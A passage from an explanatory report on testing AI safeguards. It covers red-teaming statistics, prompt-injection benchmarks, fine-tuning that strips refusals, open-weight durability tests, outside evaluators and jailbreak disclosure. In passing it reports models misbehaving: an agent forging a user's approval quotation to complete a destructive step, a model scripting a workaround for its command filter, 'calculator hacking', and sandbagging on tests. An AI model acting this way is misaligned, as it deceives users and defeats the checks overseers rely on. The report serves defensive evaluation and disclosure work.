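By this standard, if five independent campaigns find nothing, the upper bound on the chance that a sixth would succeed is 45%, even if the five sent 100,000 prompts in total. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty found a universal jailbreak. If each ran an independent campaign, the upper bound on another participant's chance of finding one is about 1.6%. That result is meaningful, but it applies only to people with similar skill, time and information, and participants who shared ideas should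 count as fewer trials.

A few campaigns can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's earlier example, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against weak safeguards and 10% of the time against adequate ones. At those rates, one campaign that finds nothing provides as much evidence as about 4,400 independent clean prompts used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

### From test prompts to real traffic

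A confidence bound applies only to prompts chosen in the same way as those in the test. Suppose the nursing app answers 2,100 questions about adult doses without a failure, giving an upper bound of 0.14% on its failure rate. If it gets every question about children's doses wrong, and a tenth of students' questions concern children, at least 10% of its answers to students are wrong. The bound is correct for questions about adult doses, but the test included none about children's doses, and adding more questions about adults wouldn't reveal the problem.

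Yu and colleagues therefore recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" rather than a probability of harm. Most test sets aren't random samples of what users do. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That collection mostly reflects ordinary use, so the gap doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

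A developer who applies a test result to real traffic must assume that the model fails about as often in use as it did in the test. The best evidence for that assumption is a record of earlier tests that predicted failures in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to produce such a record at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the failures, and after release they ran the same grader on the new model's real traffic.

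They compared this method with a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before. All four GPT-5 models they studied had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult prompts about extremism. In use, the rate of extremist content rose and fell considerably:

| Model | Failures on test prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.8 |
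| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Across nine kinds of forbidden content, the rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise the test.

The predicted rates were less reliable. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the worst was 21 times too low. That prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, some of which they have since fixed. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than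 assuming each kind of failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. It did better mainly on the kinds whose frequency changed a lot.

This is reasonable evidence for a link between replayed conversations and later use of ChatGPT, but it may not extend to other products. The main experiments excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from companies that build on OpenAI's models. A downstream company would have to make the comparison with its own users. The nursing company could take a random sample of recent dose questions, remove identifying details, have the new model answer them, and ask a pharmacist to check the answers. If many of the questions come from one class with the same homework, they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

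The company would still be assuming that next month's questions will resemble last month's. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more while a model was in use than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed its system prompts. A company can check the assumption by grading a fresh sample after release. Outsiders who can't see private records can replay public conversations, but this is less accurate. The typical error for OpenAI's models was 2.44-fold with a public collection from 2023–24 and 1.75-fold with recent private data.

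Replaying ordinary conversations is a poor way to find catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Ordinary conversations also can't show what a determined attacker would do. That evidence has to come from attack campaigns against the complete system or from records of real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such records and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

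## Testing each version in which the model is offered

A replay of old ChatGPT conversations can predict how a new model will behave in ChatGPT, but the nursing company doesn't use ChatGPT. It reaches its model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Other people use the same model in the developer's chat app, on a cloud platform, or through a programme that gives vetted organisations a less restricted version. Each is a configuration with its own access rules, safeguards, tools and settings, and GovAI wants developers to report results separately for each. In Davies's experience, safeguards perform very differently depending on how the developer exposes the model to users.

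### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme for either the life sciences or cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, states that the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields.

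A test result for one version can be badly wrong for the other. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Someone using Fable 5.2 might get much less help, because its filters could block many of the questions. The teams also had operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model.

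The difference is clearest in cybersecurity, where the previous version has more detailed figures. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. There is no matching figure for Fable 5.1. Its filters triggered consistently on the cybersecurity tests and, on most interfaces, handed the work to the older Opus 4.8, which is in effect the model a Fable 5.1 customer uses for this kind of task.

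A model that hands requests to another model also takes on that model's weaknesses. In Anthropic's automated audits, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The fallback models may be less able to help someone do harm, so this doesn't show that Fable is more dangerous. But a developer can't assume that the version with more safeguards will do better on every test.

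### With and without the developer's system prompt

Anthropic also tested the 5.1 model on the API without a system prompt and in its chat app, claude.ai, with a near-final version of the app's prompt. Neither test included the extra filters that Anthropic uses in production.

| Result | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
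| Self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety conversations handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |
| Election conversations handled appropriately | 90% | 88% |
| Legitimate single requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

The failure rate on single harmful requests was about eleven times higher on the API (5.33%) than in the app (0.47%). In many of the API failures, the model refused an explicit request about illegal drugs but then gave related practical details. Anthropic graded these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. The self-harm results have wide margins of error (14 points on the API and 7 in the app), but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The small difference in the election results could easily be due to chance.

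The choice of configuration can change which model looks safest. On single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 scored lowest of the five Claude models compared on the API, but almost as high as the best model, Fable 5, on claude.ai. A company that chose a model from the claude.ai results and then built on the API could end up with the weakest one.

Some tests use a configuration that no customer can have. Anthropic turned off every safeguard in its Claude Cowork product to test how well it resists attacks, although Cowork always runs at least one safeguard for customers. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards, and the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than the other models compared. Neither result is an estimate of how often a customer's product will fail.

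### What a downstream company may change

The nursing company will write its own system prompt, so neither column of the table describes its app. Leaving out the developer's safety instructions can make the model behave less safely, and Anthropic encourages companies that build on the API to add comparable ones. Statements in the prompt can also make the model less safe. Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In tests about violent extremism, it was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist if the request looked like an academic exercise. A prompt stating that every user is a qualified nurse doing coursework adds both a claim of authorisation and an academic purpose to every conversation, whether or not they are true.

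Mythos 5.1 is also more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that tell it to state something it knows is false, if it thinks the harm is low. If the company tells its app never to worry students about side effects, the pharmacist who checks the doses should also check the reassurances. The easiest way to find such problems is to send the same requests with the old prompt, the new one and none, and read the answers that differ.

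Another common addition is a set of documents for the model to draw on. If the app searches a library of textbooks before it answers, the model may repeat an outdated dose when it would otherwise have given the right one. A toxicology chapter can supply details that the model lacks, so a test of the model alone could underestimate how much help a user might get. The company needs to test with its real library and include some questions for which the library contains wrong answers.

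Language is easy to overlook because developers often report one total for several languages. Anthropic's 94.67% covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. If testers sent equal numbers of requests in each, the model might have failed on about 5% of requests in every language, or on 3% in six languages and 19% in the seventh. A company launching its app in Polish learns little from the total because it doesn't cover Polish. The company would need a grader that works in Polish and requests written or checked by a Polish speaker, since a poor translation may make a harmful request harder to recognise.

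When a model has tools, a bad answer can become a bad action. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied an approving quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic saw workarounds of this kind in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Even so, a company that adds a confirmation step should test whether the agent can complete that step by itself.

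A model can lose a filter when a company switches it off, moves to a platform that doesn't offer it, or qualifies for a less restricted version, or when the filter breaks. During an outage of a filter that approves agents' commands, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote and saved a script to get around future outages. If an agent has been working without a filter, turning the filter back on may therefore not restore the earlier protection. Testers should check the files and instructions the agent left behind.

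### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Some developers let a customer fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. The nursing company might use 5,000 good answers written by its tutors. None would be harmful, so the company might see no reason to repeat the safety tests.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* why fine-tuned versions of a model should be tested separately. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from about 5% to about 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to more than 15% for Llama 2. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the increase but didn't eliminate it. These models are long out of date, and the figures can't be applied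 to current ones. But a plausible explanation, which would apply to any model, is that examples in which every request is answered teach the model to comply, and that the training may overwrite some of what it learned about refusing.

More recent work found that fine-tuning can change a model in a way that a refusal test could miss. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, but it still refused most openly harmful requests. The effect didn't appear when the training examples contained the same code but the users asked for insecure code for a security class.

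Insecure code isn't harmless data, so this result differs from the one in 2023. But a company that trains a model on its old software could include a lot of flawed code without noticing. After fine-tuning, the company should repeat both the harmful and the legitimate requests and add open-ended questions on subjects far from the training data. It should also compare the new model with the original, since a failure rate of 2% is a large increase if the original's was 0.1%.

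### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

The person attacking a chatbot is usually its user, but an agent that reads email, web pages or other people's files can also be attacked by whoever wrote them. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but an agent that follows the hidden instructions forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners.

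Evaluators test an agent for prompt injection by building a realistic task, planting an instruction in something the agent will read, and checking whether the agent carries it out. They can use a fixed set of attacks or let an attacker adapt, and the results can differ as widely as they do for jailbreaks.

Gray Swan's fixed benchmark contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that people devised in its public contests. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked against several models. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 4.8% of the time against Opus 5 and 6.5% of the time against Fable 5. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it controlled a computer through the screen, where attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1%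 of the time.

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker that it trains on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then runs on the same scenarios against newer ones. It gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The results for its latest version, with the models' reasoning turned on, were:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios beaten at least once, with probes |
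|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The probes here inspect tool results, such as web pages, before the model acts on them. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks best without the probes, while Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate with them, so the better choice depends on whether the customer's version includes them. Anthropic regards the test as highly permissive toward the attacker. Real attackers seldom know the exact task in advance, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. The 12.8% shows that an attacker could exceed the 0.1% from the fixed attacks, but it doesn't predict how often the model will fail in everyday use.

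All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in this test went through its fallback model, Opus 4.8. The cybersecurity filter sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, and the attacker succeeded on almost nine in ten of those, but on none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter was meant to prevent the model from helping with hacking, but it exposed users to another danger by sending requests to a model that was easier to hijack.

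Fable 5.1 may still be possible to hijack despite the 2,826, because the filter chose which requests the model received and may have sent the most dangerous ones elsewhere. Running the same attacker with the fallback turned off would help to show whether the model resisted the attacks or the filter diverted the dangerous ones. It would also be useful to customers whose interface doesn't have a fallback. Fable 5.1 and its fallback did about equally well on the fixed benchmark, so only the adaptive test revealed the problem.

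Browser tests gave similar results. Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 110 environments, using attacks first developed against Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, 21 of them after a fallback. With "auto mode", which adds the probes and a second filter that blocks risky actions, none succeeded. Treating each environment as one independent trial gives a 95% upper bound of 2.7% on the share of similar environments where such attacks would work. That share could be higher for attacks designed against auto mode.

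Settings that seem unrelated to safety can change how often attacks succeed. Turning reasoning off raised the new coding attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 from 19.5% to 40.3%, but lowered it against Opus 5 from 90.9% to 84.9%. Anthropic's earlier system cards included Gray Swan results labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models that were actually reasoning, because an API default had changed. Testers should therefore record the settings the system used, not only the ones they intended.

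Anthropic has since released newer models, and it reported in late September that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every hidden-instruction test in its system card.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and the developer's account checks, filters, monitoring and bans don't cover the downloaded copy. Refusal training comes with the download, but further training can remove it. If the developer publishes a filter with the model, a user with bad intentions can leave it out. The developer also can't repair copies already downloaded. Davies reports much less progress on safeguards for models whose weights attackers can change directly than for closed models.

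A jailbreak test is therefore too easy for an open-weight model to pass. In a durability test, testers attack the model with access to its weights and measure how much work it takes to undo the safeguards. They fine-tune the model on harmful examples, varying the number of examples and the training settings, or suppress the internal activity associated with refusing. Then they check whether the model answers harmful requests, whether the answers are right, and whether it still writes normally. The last check matters because an attack that breaks the model hasn't produced anything useful.

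*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two defences that their designers had reported as hard to remove. Small changes to the fine-tuning attack, such as a different random seed or order of training examples, could defeat them. A developer should therefore report the worst result from many fine-tuning runs, because an attacker can keep whichever copy works best.

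A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering biological-threat material from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the protection is weaker for a product that searches documents. Filtering is also unproven for much larger models, which may be able to infer some of the missing information.

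### Measuring the safety gap

FAR.AI has published software that estimates how much danger an open-weight model's refusals are holding back. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* calls this difference the safety gap. The calculation is:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = capability after the safeguards are removed − capability before

Accuracy is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets right in a multiple-choice test. Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that it answers. The researchers created these requests by taking the questions that a filter model had marked as dangerous and rewriting them as open questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model has an accuracy of 70%, a small one has an accuracy of 40%, and both answer 10% of the dangerous requests. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% for both, the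 gap is 0.7 × 0.95 − 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.60, for the large model and 0.34 for the small one.

FAR.AI compared Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters before and after removing their safeguards. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers was enough to remove them. The original models tended to refuse the dangerous requests, while the altered ones answered most of them. Accuracy rose with model size, so the gap between the original and altered models widened. A developer who tests only a small version of a model before publishing a large one will therefore underestimate what people could do with the large one.

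The measure is crude. If each question has four options, a model that answers every request by guessing would still score 0.25. Picking the right option is also much easier than giving working instructions, and multiplying the two averages assumes that the model has as much knowledge about the requests it refuses as about those it answers. FAR.AI acknowledges that the toolkit has only two attack methods and small datasets, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same model. The trend with model size is more informative than any single score.

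A downstream company that uses an open-weight model has no outside safeguards except those it or its hosting service adds. As with any other model, the company has to test the complete product, but nobody else's test results for the outside safeguards will apply. It needs durability tests only if it will publish weights itself or let customers fine-tune them.

### Which tests to repeat

Few companies can repeat every test after every change, but a small fixed set of requests will catch large mistakes. With 300 harmful requests like Anthropic's, a company would expect one or two failures at the claude.ai rate and 16 at the API rate, so it would probably notice if someone had deleted the safety instructions. It should run this set regularly even if it has changed nothing, because the developer may have made changes. For example, the August update that cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about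 85% applied across Anthropic's products, and the model kept its name.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Move to another app, API or cloud platform | Harmful and legitimate requests on the complete product; a check of which filters, fallbacks and settings are active |
| New system prompt | The same requests with the old and new prompts; long conversations on sensitive subjects |
| New documents | Questions that the documents answer, rightly and wrongly; harmful requests on their subjects; instructions planted in a document |
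| New tool or wider permissions | Accident tests with realistic files; adaptive hidden-instruction attacks; attempts by the agent to approve its own actions |
| New language | Harmful and legitimate requests in that language, with a fluent speaker checking the grader |
| Fine-tuning, even on harmless data | All of the company's safety tests, compared with the original model; open questions on unrelated subjects |
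| Filter removed, replaced or loosened | A new attack campaign on the whole system; false blocks; hidden instructions if the product is an agent |
| New model, fallback model or default setting | A fresh sample of real requests; all past failures; hidden instructions through each model that may answer |
| Switch to an open-weight model | All of the above that apply, with the company's own filters in place |
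| Publishing weights | Durability tests with many fine-tuning runs; the safety gap at the size to be published |

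## Outside testers, reports of flaws and repeat tests

A developer can run most of these tests itself, but it chooses which results to publish and benefits if they look good. Outside testers can check the developer's claims and try attacks that its staff didn't think of. UK AISI considers the science too young for outside testers to certify that a model is safe.

### What outside testers need

Testers need enough time before release, and the developer needs more time to fix what they find. In UK AISI's early plans, even the lightest automated tests took one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and expert red teaming took longer. A developer that allows two weeks for testing will get little more than automated results. Better tools have probably shortened the automated stage since then.

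Outside testers also need access to both the finished product and its parts. If an attack on the product fails, a filter may have stopped it, or the model may not have known the answer. Trying the same request on the model without safeguards can show which. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safeguards. Several other organisations could read the models' reasoning, which can reveal a model that deliberately does badly in a test.

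Third, testers need the developer's written consent and accounts that it won't ban, because trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies.

Finally, testers need the right to publish without the developer's approval, because otherwise they can't promise readers that they will report unfavorable results. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. They also classed results from unreleased models and the contract's terms as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers did publish.

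### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing unnamed people, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared losing trade secrets, but such secrets can also be evidence about a model's risks.

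Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun working inside the company. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. The terms of three of these arrangements were:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
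|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the company can remove | Sensitive information in preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
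| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

METR has the widest access of the three. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. NPR likewise found in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot was much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish.

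Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can remove much of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and described what was missing, so readers know they are relying on its judgement. A report on safeguards might lose less evidence, because it would probably reveal less about research methods, which are unusually valuable to competitors. It might also lose more, because details of a working attack are dangerous.

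An extra restriction applies to what OpenAI employees tell Apollo Research. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

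OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay makes sense while the company fixes a flaw, but one without a time limit could have much the same effect as a veto. The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is a bigger restriction. If Transluce finds a serious problem in a model that OpenAI uses but never releases, the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public.

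OpenAI's first assessments mostly concern what models do during training and inside the company. For example, Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This work matters for accidents, but the nursing company will learn little from it about whether a student can jailbreak its app.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made commitments to the US government under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, which signed in September, says the Accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its embedded assessments meet its own commitments under the Accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible. But a pledge to work with an auditor doesn't in itself give the auditor any particular access or a right to publish.

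### Who counts as independent

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for frontier AI companies not to own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them based on their findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

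The forum also has a detailed standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has serious gaps, because its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and because donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum could close those gaps by asking for more disclosure.

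Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody threatens it. This objection is harder to answer. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and plans a deeper assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled. Transluce may well be entirely frank, but readers can't tell how much it has to lose by being so. The incentive would be weaker if someone other than the developer chose the evaluators and guaranteed their access. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

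### From a new jailbreak to a tested fix

People outside the developer find most jailbreaks. Suppose an independent researcher finds a way of framing requests that gets a model to answer dangerous questions about toxins. The researcher should stop testing once the flaw is clear and record the model, interface, settings, date and number of attempts. The report to the developer should explain the method, because a screenshot of one bad answer doesn't show how to reproduce the flaw.

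The developer then tries to reproduce the result in the same configuration. It should make enough attempts to catch a jailbreak that works only some of the time. If the jailbreak works one time in five, five attempts have a 33% chance of all failing (0.8⁵), and the developer needs 14 to bring that chance below 5%. It should also try the jailbreak on its other models and check how much the answers would help an attacker, including whether a weaker model would give the same help anyway.

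A quick fix is to block the reported prompt. This stops people from copying it but may leave the weakness that made it work. A broader fix trains the filter or the model on many versions of the attack. These invented results show why a retest has to go beyond the original prompt:

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The reported prompt, successes in 20 attempts | 16 | 0 |
| 100 versions that the developer used to build the fix, successes | 72 | 1 |
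| 100 new versions from a team that hasn't seen the fix, successes | 70 | 34 |
| Legitimate toxicology questions blocked, of 1,000 | 20 | 45 |

The developer has not fully solved the problem, although the first two rows suggest it has. The third row shows that 34 of the 100 new versions still work, probably because the filter learned the wording of the examples and not the method behind them. The fix also blocks 25 more legitimate questions in every thousand, as the last row shows. The developer should try again, keeping the new versions out of training so that they remain a fair test.

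Even if all 100 new versions failed, an attacker could combine the same idea with something else. For instance, blocking one combination of FAR.AI's techniques leaves the individual techniques available for other combinations. The retest should therefore end with attacks by red teamers who know about the fix and can adapt to it. Anthropic's high blocking rate for the Amazon technique is good evidence about that technique, but it doesn't show how well the new classifier stops other ways of getting the same help.

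### Where to send the report

A researcher who discovers a jailbreak may have trouble finding anyone to report it to. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that many developers offer no official way to report jailbreaks, while those that do usually demand broad secrecy and grade reports by rules they don't publish. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

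In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint, but neither option lets them describe a jailbreak method.

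OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and under Anthropic's, participants can't disclose even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. A researcher may therefore be unable to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

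Developers have good reasons for some of this. Publishing a universal jailbreak before the developer fixes it lets any attacker use it, and a bounty with vetted participants reduces that danger. Google also argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and don't suit a programme built for ordinary bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, a quick report is valuable, though the developer still has to show that the class is blocked.

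These reasons justify a delay much better than they justify permanent silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. This seems a reasonable compromise. Anthropic already goes further for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

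Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from acknowledging reports, because a record that a company knew of a danger could help someone who later sues it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes legal protection for developers that let independent testers examine their models and then deal with the risks the testers identify.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected developer and publish how long fixes take. Software security has had a similar body since 1988, a US centre called CERT/CC, which coordinates fixes between companies. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process. A clearinghouse would have to guard its collection of working jailbreaks carefully.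 It would also need a different rule for open-weight models, since their developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

### The concerns about Fable 5

Anthropic says the June export controls that led it to suspend Fable 5 followed the report of the Amazon jailbreak. The controls came days after the model's launch.

SecureBio adds that officials raised their concerns through back-channel talks, and that the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. The 90-minute figure is less certain than the rest because SecureBio is repeating a report. The department has since lifted the restrictions but can reimpose them.

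If the reported deadline is right, Anthropic had almost no time to reproduce the jailbreak and compare the results with weaker models' before it had to act. When it did make the comparison, the weaker models could do much of the same work. A reporting address alone probably wouldn't have helped, because Amazon sells Anthropic's models and presumably knew whom to call. Anthropic and the government lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is and how quickly to respond.

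Anthropic later published a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and opened its new reporting programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the company still runs a closed programme for weapons jailbreaks. Outside pressure may explain the timing, but a leaked jailbreak for biological weapons could also do more damage than one for finding software flaws, which is a reason to treat the two differently.

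### When to test again

An outside assessment describes the system on the day of the test. UK AISI suggests testing again when a model overtakes the previous best, when the developer changes the system substantially, or when outsiders discover new ways to bring out its abilities or get past its safeguards. A developer could turn this into a schedule like the following:

| Trigger | Tests to repeat | When |
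|---|---|---|
| New model version | All safeguard tests and a new attack campaign, on the version that customers will get | Before release |
| New attack | The attack and fresh variants, on every model and configuration still on sale | Within a day of the report, and again after the fix |
| Changed filter or threshold | All past jailbreaks, harmful and legitimate requests, and an adaptive attack on the whole system | Before the change takes effect |
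| Rise in capability, including from new tools or agent software | Capability tests, the risk estimate, and a longer attack campaign if the estimate requires one | Before wider access, or as soon as the developer learns of it |
| No known change | A fixed set of requests and a short attack campaign on the live product | Weekly for the requests, every three months for the campaign |

The intervals are suggestions, and a developer with a very capable model may need shorter ones. The last row covers changes that nobody announced, such as the fall in GPT-5.5's refusals that Marshall and colleagues found between May and July, although the model's name stayed the same.

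A rise in capability is easy to overlook because the safeguards may work exactly as before. In the invented hospital example, the safeguards had to resist a universal jailbreak for about seven weeks to keep the added damage below $10 million a year. If the unprotected model became twice as helpful per month of work, that time would rise to about 12 weeks, and eight weeks of unsuccessful red-teaming would no longer be enough evidence.

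When a new attack appears, the developer should also test it on older models, because they may still answer requests that a newer model's filters divert to them. Opus 4.8 did so when attackers hijacked Fable 5.1's coding agent.

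## What developers should tell downstream users

The nursing company can't repeat most of the developer's tests. It has no red team, and it could lose its account for trying to get weapons advice out of the model. It has to rely on what the developer tells it, and a phrase such as "robust safeguards" doesn't help it decide what to build or what to check.

### What to include, and why

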